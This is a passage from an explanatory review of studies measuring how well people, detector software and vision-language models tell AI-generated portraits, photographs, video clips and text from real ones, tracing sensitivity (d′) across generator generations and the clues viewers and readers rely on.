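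The most interesting difference is the editing, which Kramer and colleagues did because ChatGPT's portraits were of uniformly high quality, while the real photographs varied in lighting and sharpness. If the portraits had a recognizable style, these adjustments would have removed much of it. Kim and Kim's participants most often said they looked for odd texture or a painting-like appearance, which might describe such a style. Among people using phones, those who mentioned texture scored about four points higher than otherwise similar people who didn't. Kim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that texture was the only one of nine visual clues associated with higher accuracy.

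If house style explains most of the gap, it was close to the last flaw in ChatGPT's portraits, and anyone could fix it with free photo-editing software. Showing people the same portraits before and after editing would settle the question, but neither team did this.

The way the researchers made the portraits may also have contributed. A photograph contains far more detail than a description of it, so ChatGPT had more to work from in the study by Kramer and colleagues. The two teams may have used different image generators. Kim and Kim say they used GPT-4o's built-in generator, while Kramer and colleagues say ChatGPT passed its requests to a separate model, DALL·E.

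Kim and Kim gave participants four practice portraits with the correct answers, which could have taught them what ChatGPT and Imagen portraits look like. Kramer and colleagues included four badly distorted faces as an attention check, which might have led participants to expect every fake to look distorted. However, longer training raised accuracy on GAN faces by only about ten points, so practice is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

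Picking the best images can make fakes much harder to spot. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged deliberately difficult pictures, including portraits, from the generator Midjourney, and were right 54% of the time. The StyleGAN2 faces that Miller and colleagues used had also been checked for obvious flaws. But selection probably explains little of the difference between the two ChatGPT tests, since both teams matched one portrait to each photograph.

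The remaining possibility is public familiarity. By 2025 most people had seen plenty of generated pictures, and Kim and Kim found that those who saw them more often did somewhat better. But they caution that a single test can't show whether people have improved. Other results from 2025 make a general improvement doubtful, because untrained people still did worse than chance on both the edited ChatGPT portraits and the StyleGAN3 faces. People hadn't become more suspicious of photographs either. When Kramer and colleagues reused 96 photographs from Nightingale and Farid's study, participants judged 58% of them real, up from 51% in the earlier study. Familiarity may have taught people to recognise the look of particular popular generators, which wouldn't help once someone had edited that look away.

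Kramer and colleagues also tested faces that people already knew, using ChatGPT to make new pictures of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and editing them in the same way. Participants were right only 52% of the time, although this should have been harder for the generator because each picture had to resemble a particular person as well as look realistic. Knowing a celebrity's face well helped participants accept genuine photographs but didn't help them detect fakes. Another group, who saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real, were right 58% of the time.

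### AI models judge the same portraits

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues published results for 19 vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The models judged 198 of the 210 portraits from Kim and Kim's test, after seeing the same practice examples as the human participants. The best of the 14 models tested in June scored 87.1%, about the same as adults in their 20s and 30s. Of the five newer models tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, and Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also raised the many false alarms described in the first section. The weakest model scored 58.3%, lower than the average for people in their 60s.

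The best models' results show that the portraits contain more evidence than most people use. People could therefore lose the ability to tell generated faces from real ones well before machines do. However, the researchers warn that the portraits had been publicly available since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them. The models were also inconsistent, changing their answers on about a quarter of the portraits over six runs with different practice examples.

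Mostly the same portraits were difficult for people and models. Like the human participants, 15 of the 19 models detected fewer ChatGPT portraits than Imagen ones. This suggests that the difference comes from the pictures themselves and has little to do with people's experience with either product.

The models' explanations were much less informative than their answers. About half of the explanations mentioned overly smooth surfaces. Answers that mentioned smoothness were right 24 percentage points more often than average on generated portraits, but 78 points less often on photographs. A model that had called a portrait fake tended to describe it as too smooth, whether or not it was fake. Human judges may do something similar, so the complaints about texture and painting-like faces are weaker evidence of a house style than they first appear.

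### Whether the crossing came undone

Faces from StyleGAN3, whose software is freely available, still fooled untrained judges in the study that Gray and colleagues published in November 2025. But general-purpose generators had become the usual way to make a picture of a person, and people could recognize their unedited portraits as generated. To someone looking at a typical fake profile picture, it may well have seemed that people had regained the ability to spot fakes. A deceiver who wanted a face that people would not recognize as generated could still use an older generator in 2025, or spend a few minutes editing a newer one's output.

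As far as anyone can tell, generated faces first became indistinguishable from real ones quickly and fairly smoothly. At 64 pixels, d′ fell from between 2.6 and 3.7 to zero in under two years, with the largest drop at ProGAN. At full size there are only two measurements, 1.2 for StyleGAN and about zero for StyleGAN2, from tests that used different judges and different methods of choosing photographs. Nobody tested the versions in between, so it is unclear whether d′ at full size fell gradually or suddenly.

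Kim and Kim made their portraits in July 2025, so their result is weak evidence about the generators of late 2026. Newer generators have already reached the threshold on other subjects. In Tan and colleagues' study of fake legal evidence, people did no better than guessing when they judged pictures of damaged goods and similar objects from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max. If unedited portraits from those generators pass a repeat of Kim and Kim's test, people will have been able to reliably spot faces from the most popular generators for a year or two at most.

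## Generated photographs and video

Portraits are easy to generate because they usually show one face against a plain or blurred background. In a picture of a family dinner, the generator must also correctly render hands, cutlery, lettering, shadows and the way people sit together. In a video, it must keep all of these correct from frame to frame. Any of them could be the last flaw to disappear. According to a popular account, generators made mistakes with hands after they had fixed the other flaws.

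### From 71% to 54%

US adults correctly identified images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator launched in 2022, as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Das reports these figures in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. If the figures are accuracies from a test that showed one image at a time, and viewers didn't favor either answer, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.1 to 0.2.

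Two averages can't show whether d′ halved steadily, about every year and a half, or dropped suddenly in 2024. An average for all recent models also hides large differences between them, since people were still right 85% of the time in Kim and Kim's portrait test.

In a smaller series of surveys, the firm Conjointly asked Americans to sort real images from generated ones in June 2023, October 2024 and September 2025. *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* reports that the share of people who got at least 70% right dropped between the first two surveys. None of the 310 people in the second survey sorted every image correctly. Davenport (2025), the firm's marketing manager, writes that accuracy had fallen to chance by the third.

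People therefore seem to have lost the ability to tell generated images from photographs in at least two steps rather than in a single jump. But the evidence is thin. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports that the 301 people in the last survey saw only six photographs and six images generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Swapping one or two of those pictures could have moved the result by several points.

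Repeated surveys also can't separate improvements in the generators from changes in the people judging the pictures. Testing several generators on the same people at the same time avoids this problem. Högemann, Betke and Thomas had 104 people judge 25 photographs and 25 generated pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors, made with five generators. According to Tan and colleagues, detection was substantially lower for the more advanced generators, so at least part of the decline comes from the pictures themselves.

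### What diffusion models got wrong

Midjourney and its early rivals are diffusion models. During training, software takes a picture x (or a compressed version of it) and mixes in random noise ε:

noisy picture = a·x + b·ε,

where a shrinks and b grows as the picture gets noisier. A neural network learns to estimate the noise, and training reduces its average squared error. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, guided by the written request. Nothing in this procedure counts fingers. A sixth finger changes only a small part of the picture and so adds little to the error, which is probably one reason early diffusion models could put convincing skin on a malformed hand.

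Kamali and colleagues sorted the flaws in images made by diffusion models into five kinds. Visitors to their website made 749,828 judgments, 539,749 of them in the main phase, which used 450 generated images and 149 photographs. The researchers then marked the flaws in the 218 generated images that people had identified less than 80% of the time. Visitors also left 34,675 comments on why an image looked generated, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 to sort these by topic.

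| Kind of flaw | Examples | Share of the 218 images | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Backpack strap merging into a jacket, slack guitar strings, garbled lettering | 59% | 21% |
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, overlong neck, empty gaze | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, film-like lighting | 39% | 30% |
| Physical | Shadows in conflicting directions, wrong reflections | 9% | 15% |
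| Sociocultural | Businessmen hugging at a formal meeting in Japan, soldiers in the wrong uniform | 6% | 4% |

Complaints about bodies were by far the most common, but only some were about hands, since the category also includes eyes, mouths, skin and expressions. The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, because visitors commented on every image, whereas the researchers left out blatant fakes when they marked flaws.

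The visibility of the flaws mattered more than their number. One picture had a malformed hand, a misshapen table, odd wall panels and an overly soft face, yet only 38% of viewers recognized it as generated. In another, three students had obviously wrong fingers, and 84% of viewers recognized it as generated.

### Whether fixing hands was enough

*Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?* (Furze, 2026) lists extra fingers, vacant stares and strange lettering as the signs that identified generated images until late 2024, when the major models improved noticeably. By January 2026, Furze was willing to bet that the average viewer could no longer reliably recognize a generated image. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* in July 2026 said that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared.

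If malformed hands had been the main sign that an image was generated, pictures with few or no hands should have passed as real much earlier. Kamali and colleagues grouped their images by type of scene, which allows a rough check. The d′ values here are calculated from the average rates.

| Scene | Generated images caught | Photographs recognized | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait, face and torso | 72.7% | 71.1% | 1.2 |
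| One person, full figure | 77.2% | 75.5% | 1.4 |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% | 1.4 |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% | 1.3 |

Portraits were, on average, only slightly harder to recognize as generated than full figures, which show far more hands. The real gap was probably wider, because the averages exclude images that more than 90% of people recognized, and portraits were easier than other scenes to generate without obvious flaws. About 16% of portraits were among the hardest tenth of images to recognize, compared with 3% of posed groups. Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier to identify as generated, though candid groups, which they consider the most complex, don't fit this pattern well.

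*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analyses about 287,000 judgments from more than 12,500 people who took "Real or Not", an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers. Participants were right 62% of the time. They scored 65% on portraits and 59% on natural scenes, according to Particle.news' *Humans Identify AI Images With Just 62% Accuracy, Study Shows*. People in a picture apparently made it slightly easier to judge, but viewers still did better than guessing on natural scenes, where they couldn't look for errors in hands.

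A test of paintings and other art supports the same conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* excluded generated pictures with misshapen hands or garbled text. Readers' median score at telling generated pictures from human-made ones was still 60%. No comparison group saw the excluded pictures, so we can't say how much those flaws would have raised the score.

Kamali and colleagues also compared detection rates for different flaws among the 218 harder images. Viewers recognized as generated 65.0% of the images with anatomical flaws, 64.9% of those with stylistic flaws and 64.1% of those with functional flaws, such as a badly drawn buckle. The rates are similar partly because the researchers had removed the images with the most glaring errors and because many images had several kinds of flaw. Still, viewers detected images with subtle anatomical errors about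 as often as those with functional ones.

When viewers had unlimited time instead of one second, their detection rate rose by 18 percentage points for images with functional flaws, but by only 11 points for those with anatomical or stylistic flaws. People can spot a strange hand at a glance, but they take longer to notice slack strings on a tennis racket. Fixing hands would therefore have done the most to fool people scrolling quickly, which may be why the change seemed so dramatic online. Careful viewers could still have spotted fakes by errors in straps, rackets and lettering.

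Hands were evidently one conspicuous flaw among several. Redrawing only the hands in a set of older generated images and showing people both versions would test this directly.

Teaching people about the flaws in generated images doesn't necessarily help them catch more fakes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* tested a 30-minute course on 32 US government analysts. The course raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly because they recognized real images 14.2 points more often.

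### Choosing the best pictures

The 17-point fall that Das reports is about as large as the drop that careful image selection can produce. Kamali and colleagues compared their hand-picked images with new, unselected ones made from the same prompts. Hand-picking lowered detection by 19.0 points for Adobe's Firefly, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 7.8 for Midjourney. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, people detected the hand-picked image 37% of the time, while detection rates for twelve new images ranged from 42% to 83%, with a median of 59%. Any series that compares old and new generators has to select images from both in the same way, or its results may reflect differences in selection rather than in the generators.

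Deceivers can also fool people before the generator's average output is good enough to do so, because they can choose the best of many attempts. If one image in 50 is good enough to pass as real, someone who makes 20 images and can recognize a good one has a 33% chance of getting at least one. If the generator improves until one image in ten passes, the chance rises to 88%.

The prompt also affects how convincing an image is. Requests for a portrait of a blonde American professor tended to give convincing results, while requests for a family photo of a Persian woman astronaut with her husband and two toddlers tended to give obvious fakes. Kamali and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between how often people identified a hand-picked image as fake and how often, on average, they did so for new images generated from the same prompt.

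Pavão took real photographs with captions beginning "a man" or "a woman", ran each caption through Midjourney version 7 several times and kept the most realistic result. People correctly identified 55.8% of the photographs and 51.8% of the generated images, which implies a d′ of about 0.2. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, so a few were easy despite this selection. Pavão argues that the selection is realistic because people who post generated pictures also choose their best ones.

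PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) quotes the researchers calling the 62% accuracy in Microsoft's quiz "only slightly higher than flipping a coin". That accuracy implies a d′ of about 0.6, which is still some way from the threshold and about three times the sensitivity that Pavão's participants showed.

Picking the best of several generated images didn't always help as much. Joe Youngblood showed 4,016 Americans pairs of images, one real and one generated, choosing each generated image from five attempts. DIYPhotography's *Most Americans Aren’t Fooled by AI Images, Study Shows* reports that they identified the generated one 71.6% of the time, a d′ of about 0.8. Results varied widely between pairs. The Phoblographer reports that 89% spotted the fake Scarlett Johansson and only 18% the fake Eiffel Tower. Guessing would have made about half of them right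 about the Eiffel Tower, so most of them must have seen something in the real photograph that looked fake.

### Five seconds of someone talking

Video generators became good enough for similar tests a little later. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of one person speaking, such as a video blogger, a politician at a podium or a studio guest. A language model described each clip, and seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 produced 2,420 fakes from the descriptions. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged a sample of these clips mixed with clips from two other collections. Every clip was five seconds long and silent.

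| Collection | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.8 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.1 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.3 |

The paper's subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", and the researchers describe 52.6% as barely above chance. But the students called only 24% of the real clips fake, less than half the rate for generated ones. With a d′ of 0.8, they would pick the real clip from a pair about 71% of the time. (The counts for individual generators add up to 51.1% caught, which makes little difference.)

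Reading the table as a trend over time is also misleading, because Celeb-DF++ contains face swaps and animated faces, whereas generators made every part of the DF26 fakes. A face swap keeps the real body, background and much of the movement, so less of the video can look fake. Students caught only 47.6% of the Celeb-DF++ fakes from a collection published in 2020, a smaller share than they caught from some generators released in 2026.

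The table shows the results for each generator, along with its Elo rating, which reflects how often viewers on the testing site Artificial Analysis prefer its videos to those of other generators. For the three open systems, Shykula and colleagues also made clips that started from the first frame of the real video.

| Generator | Released | Elo, August 2026 | Caught, made from text | Caught, made from a real first frame |
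|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | January 2026 | 1,221 | 76.5% | – |
| Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | 1,213 | 47.5% | – |
| Kling 3.0 | February 2026 | 1,212 | 58.5% | – |
| Wan 2.6 | December 2025 | 1,185 | 75.2% | – |
| LTX 2.3 (open, faster version) | March 2026 | 1,120 | 45.4% | 25.2% |
| Wan 2.2 (open) | July 2025 | 1,106 | 52.1% | 33.6% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | November 2025 | 1,016 | 42.7% | 46.0% |

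Viewers preferred the commercial generators' videos, but the students recognized 65% of those clips as generated, compared with only 47% of the clips that open systems made from text. The newer Wan 2.6 was much easier to detect than Wan 2.2. Each figure is based on only about 100 to 130 answers, and the commercial clips included no politicians at podiums, so small differences mean little. But quality ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether a video will pass as real, as they were for synthetic voices. Perhaps viewers like polished lighting and flawless skin, which also make a casual video look suspicious.

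LTX 2.3 reached the threshold when it started from a real frame. Students called 25.2% of those clips fake, almost the same percentage as for real clips, though with 107 answers a d′ of up to about 0.3 remains possible. Software detectors did fairly well on these clips, so the clips still contained traces that people couldn't see.

Starting from a real frame works like the component swaps described earlier for synthetic voices. The frame supplies a real person, room and lighting, and the generator adds the movement. This lowered d′ from about 0.6 to zero for LTX 2.3 and from 0.8 to 0.3 for Wan 2.2, so those clips had probably been detectable mostly because of how they looked rather than how they moved. The real frame did not lower d′ for HunyuanVideo, which suggests that its clips were detectable because of their movement.

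Two other tests from 2026 found that people performed well above chance. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people and 95 software detectors. On phone videos of everyday activities, people scored 78% and the detectors 54%. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports that people caught 70.7% of fake videos and were right about 98.9% of the videos they called fake. If real and fake videos were equally common, people mislabeled fewer than 1% of the real ones as fake, which would give a d′ of about 3. However, precision this high is easier to reach when most of the videos are fake.

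### Motion, sound and length

Movement creates flaws that still pictures cannot have. A hand can look normal in every frame yet gain a finger between two of them, and a face can change slightly as it turns. Kamali and colleagues give an example of a video with this kind of anatomical error, which they never saw in still images. *Is this real?* (2026) found that people performed at chance on still deepfakes but outperformed software on video, according to its abstract as quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz. That fits the idea that movement helps people, though it may only mean that the software was bad at video.

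With sound, viewers can also judge the voice, the acoustics of the room and whether the words match the lips. The students who watched DF26 saw muted clips, so they could judge none of these. Muting can hide what is fake about a clip. In DeepSpeak v2, a program called LatentSync alters a speaker's lips to fit new words, and students caught only 45% of its clips without hearing those words. Voices may already pass as human on their own in short sentences, but a convincing voice can still be slightly out of sync with a convincing face.

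A longer video has more opportunities for all of these errors. If a viewer has a probability q of noticing something wrong in each second, independently of the other seconds, these probabilities combine in the same way as those for the separate flaws in the second section.

| Chance of noticing a flaw per second | Caught in 5 seconds | Caught in 1 minute | Length at which half of viewers catch it |
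|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 95% | 14 seconds |
| 1% | 5% | 45% | 69 seconds |
| 0.2% | 1% | 11% | 5.8 minutes |

On this model, as generators steadily improve, short clips become indistinguishable from real video before longer ones do. Each halving of q roughly doubles how long a clip can run before half its viewers notice something. Generated video would therefore pass a test with five-second clips years before it passed one with ten-minute interviews.

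However, the seconds of a video aren't independent. Some flaws, such as waxy skin, are visible from the start, and watching for another minute may reveal little more. Other errors build up over time. Shykula and colleagues point out that clips generated from a real first frame have drifted furthest from it by the last frame, so LTX 2.3 might well fail with thirty-second clips.

Viewing time differs from the amount of footage, since the students could replay each five-second clip up to ten times. Their wrong answers took longer than their right ones (a median of 8.7 seconds against 6.5). Pavão found the reverse with still images, where slower answers were more often correct. People spend longer on difficult items, which makes slow answers less accurate, but they also notice more when they look longer, which makes slow answers more accurate. Kamali and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning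 viewing times at random. For video, researchers could cut one set of clips to random lengths and measure directly how quickly the giveaways accumulate.

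## Generated text

Generated text shows the clearest trend in detection accuracy, because OpenAI trained eight language models that differed mainly in size and tested them all on readers in the same way. Readers' accuracy in telling generated text from human writing fell from 76% with the smallest model to 52% with the largest. Yet a few years later, five people who used chatbots for their writing work could identify articles by much better models almost without error.

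### Eight sizes of GPT-3

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word is and choosing one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could distinguish real news articles from ones written by GPT-3 and seven smaller versions. Each model wrote articles to match the titles and subtitles of 25 real ones. A program chose among five attempts by word count alone, so nobody could pick the most convincing. About 80 Americans per model, who were asked not to look anything up, each judged 25 articles of about 200 words, roughly half of them generated. The accuracy figures leave out "I don't know" answers, and the d′ values rest on the assumption that readers favored neither answer.

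| Parameters | Accuracy | 95% interval | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% | 1.4 |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 0.6 |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 0.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 0.5 |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 0.3 |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% | 0.1 |

Brown and colleagues fitted a power law to these results, accuracy = a·x^(−b), where x is the number of parameters. Refitting it to the rounded figures gives b ≈ 0.046, so making a model ten times larger lowers accuracy by about a tenth of its value. The same formula, fitted to only the seven smaller models, predicts 49% for the largest, close to the actual 52%. But the formula has no floor at 50%, and it gives 46% for a model ten times larger than GPT-3, which would mean that generated articles looked more human than human-written ones.

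Readers caught the 760-million-parameter model more often than the next smaller one, which interrupts the otherwise smooth decline in detection. Each model had its own group of readers, and the groups may not have been alike. The researchers excluded 24 of the 81 people in the 760-million-parameter model's group for failing an internet check, compared with 5 to 14 in each of the others.

The intermediate sizes also fill the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The largest GPT-2 model, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Judging by the table, someone who followed only the flagship models would have seen accuracy fall from about 62% to 52% in a single step.

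The result applies to people who read a short article and can't check its facts. Readers correctly identified GPT-3's most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written only 12% of the time. The article included the false claim that an earlier split, in 1968, had created the Evangelical United Brethren Church. Anyone who looked it up would have found that this church merged with the Methodists that year.

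### What untrained readers noticed

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) reported similar results for stories beginning "Once upon a time", local news and recipes. In the study, 780 online workers each read five passages, cut off soon after 100 words. Workers correctly judged whether a passage was human or generated 57.9% of the time when the generator was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

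Many of these readers expected machines to write badly. One wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer". Readers in the GPT-3 groups called about two thirds of all passages human. In a sample of their comments, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content.

Short lessons only slightly improved people's ability to tell GPT-3 text from human writing. Clark and colleagues tested three kinds on 1,170 new participants. Written advice raised accuracy to 52%, comparing pairs of passages raised it to 53%, and practising on three passages with explained answers raised it to 55%. Only the last gain was statistically significant. People who had practised identified about half of the GPT-3 passages instead of about a third, but they also mistook slightly more of the human passages for machine-written ones.

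People do somewhat better than chance at noticing where a text switches from human to machine. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) introduced an online game in which players read a passage one sentence at a time and say when they think a machine has taken over. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), by the same team, analyzed 21,646 rounds played by university students, mostly with text from versions of GPT-2. Players picked the exact sentence where the switch occurred 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In rounds that contained generated text, they picked a generated sentence 72.3% of the time. So in roughly half of the rounds, they noticed the switch only after missing at least one generated sentence.

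Players earned five points for picking the exact sentence where the passage switched, and one fewer for each sentence they were late. They averaged 2.08, against 1.31 for guessing. They averaged only 2.75 even when the passage switched to an unrelated news article, which should have been obvious, so a low score in this game is weak evidence that the writing was convincing.

Players who cited irrelevance, contradiction or a lack of common sense as the fault in a sentence averaged about 2.5 points, while those who cited grammar averaged 1.8. Recipes were the easiest kind of text to judge, since a reader can notice a step that adds cream when the ingredients include none. One group of students got a guide to typical errors and extra credit for high scores, and they improved with practice, while another group that got neither did not improve.

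### Readers who work with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles. Four of the freelancers either didn't use chatbots or didn't use them for writing. On a first set of 60 articles, those four labeled 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles and 51.7% of the human ones as AI-generated, a d′ of about 0.1. For the five who often used chatbots for writing or editing, the figures were 92.7% and 4.0%, a d′ of 3.2.

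These five experts judged four more sets, for a total of 300 articles, without any training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. Five is a small sample, and the researchers had noticed the first expert because of a nearly perfect score. But they recruited the other four for having a similar background, and those four did about as well, so the first expert's score is unlikely to have been just luck.

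The experts explained every answer. The table shows how often they mentioned the most common kinds of clue, whether or not they were right.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What suggested a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No mistakes, few dashes |
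| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounding like the article |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation |

The other four freelancers also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word, while the experts knew which words chatbots overuse. The experts also knew that human writers make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots, whereas the others assumed the opposite.

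Russell and colleagues then came close to fixing all the known flaws at once. They compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, to write articles that would get past a reader who followed it. One expert, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human, caught none of the articles. The other four still caught 87% to 100%, but one of them also mistook 23% of the human writers for AI. The articles had more varied names, for example, but gave people titles such as "Dr." far more often than human journalists do.

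No single remaining flaw gave these articles away, and different experts relied on different clues. Only one expert noticed the names, though 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's included someone named Emily or Sarah.

### How chatbots acquired a style

The GPT-3 of 2020 had learned only to continue text, much of it from the web. Developers now train such a "base" model further to be a helpful assistant. They reward answers that people or other models rate highly and penalize it for straying too far from its original habits. In the standard mathematical version, the ideal result of this training gives each text y a probability

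p(assistant writes y) ∝ p(base model writes y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old habits. Suppose that 5% of a base model's essays end on a hopeful note, and that raters' liking for such endings multiplies their odds by 20. About half of the assistant's essays will then end hopefully. A hopeful ending isn't suspicious in itself, because people write them too. A reader has to see many of the assistant's essays to notice the habit, which would explain why regular users do so much better.

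Comparisons of base models and assistants support this account. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), both kinds of model continued the same human-written openings, and the assistants' continuations shared less wording with a large collection of human text than the base models' did. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the stylistic range of human writing. The oldest base model tested, davinci-002, did well on a measure where most others failed, while some texts from the assistant version of GPT-3.5 clustered around nearly the same values. These statistics describe the texts and don't show how many readers would notice the differences.

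A more capable model could therefore be easier to recognize than a weaker one. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) found a case of this with online discussions in *The Collective Turing Test*. They showed 203 people pairs of Reddit threads responding to the same post, one real and one generated, and asked which was human. People were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the fake thread, but only 56% when the weaker Llama 3 70B had. Those figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.6 and 0.2. In an earlier experiment by Park and colleagues with GPT-3, people were right 59% of the time, although paid workers wrote the human comments.

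Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's writing was too polished for Reddit and that Llama was trained on more social media. About half of the people who did best mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor. The models were prompted only to behave like Reddit users, without being given personalities, so a better prompt might have removed some of these clues.

Overall, 39% of the fakes passed, which the researchers compare with a 30% pass mark often associated with the Turing test. But in a paired test, perfect fakes would pass 50% of the time. Unlike judges in a live conversation, these readers also couldn't question the writers.

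### Short stories

Most readers still can't use these habits of style to identify AI-written fiction. In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), 905 people read stories by humans and ChatGPT and did no better than chance at guessing the origin of each. Self-described experts on AI did better than others, but self-described experts on literature did not. This fits the finding by Russell and colleagues that experience with chatbots helps people recognize generated text.

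The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that only four in ten participants correctly identified the chatbot's stories. If they were choosing between one human and one generated story, several hundred people would be very unlikely to score that low by guessing. In that case, they must have noticed a difference and misread it, as people did with StyleGAN2's White faces.

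Another Villanova experiment suggests why. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with an authorship label that was sometimes false. They rated the generated stories as better and more absorbing on average, but they gave any story higher ratings when it was labelled as human. Readers who assume the better story is the human one will therefore tend to choose wrongly. With only six stories, however, the preference for the generated ones may depend heavily on which human stories the researchers chose.

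Results are similar for other kinds of short text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-introductions were written by a person or generated, and were right 50–52% of the time. It also cites a study in which people classified poems correctly 46.6% of the time and rated the generated ones higher for rhythm and beauty.

### What software can identify

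Software has long been able to identify generated text that fools people. In *Identifying Automatically Generated Headlines using Transformers* (2020), the headlines were about six words long and came from either GPT-2 or a journalist. A program classified 85.7% of them correctly, while people scored about 35 points lower. People can also identify generated text that fools software. On the o1-pro articles that followed the guidebook, the experts' majority vote was always right, but the commercial detector GPTZero detected 47% of the generated articles and the open-source detector Binoculars only 7%.

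Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The human text consisted of 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from short, plain prompts and another 297 from five samples of an author's work with instructions to imitate the style.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
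|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Five samples were enough for a substantial minority of passages to escape detection, particularly scientific ones. Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's scientific imitations. The table counts a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, and counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%. The three programs detected fiction most easily, missing only 1–5% of the imitations, while the Villanova readers couldn't recognize ChatGPT's stories at all.

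General-purpose chatbots have since caught up with these specialized programs. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave language models single documents, averaging 751 words, and asked who had written the prose. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. On a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully generated texts, as did Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. (One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer.)

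Mixed authorship is harder to recognize. When a model had written, rewritten or polished a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 classified the text as AI-written 81% of the time. Some of the edits changed only about 2% of the words, so "AI-written" may not be the right label for those texts.

By late 2026, chatbots from different companies had recognizably different styles. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the company behind 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Its explanations and those of two other models associated GPT with hedging and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with clichés and piled-up adjectives. The clues had also changed since the earlier experiment with human experts, so a reader who learned them in 2024 would have to keep learning new ones. Those experts thought machines avoided dashes, whereas the models treated dashes with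 spaces around them as a sign of Claude.

### Paragraphs and books

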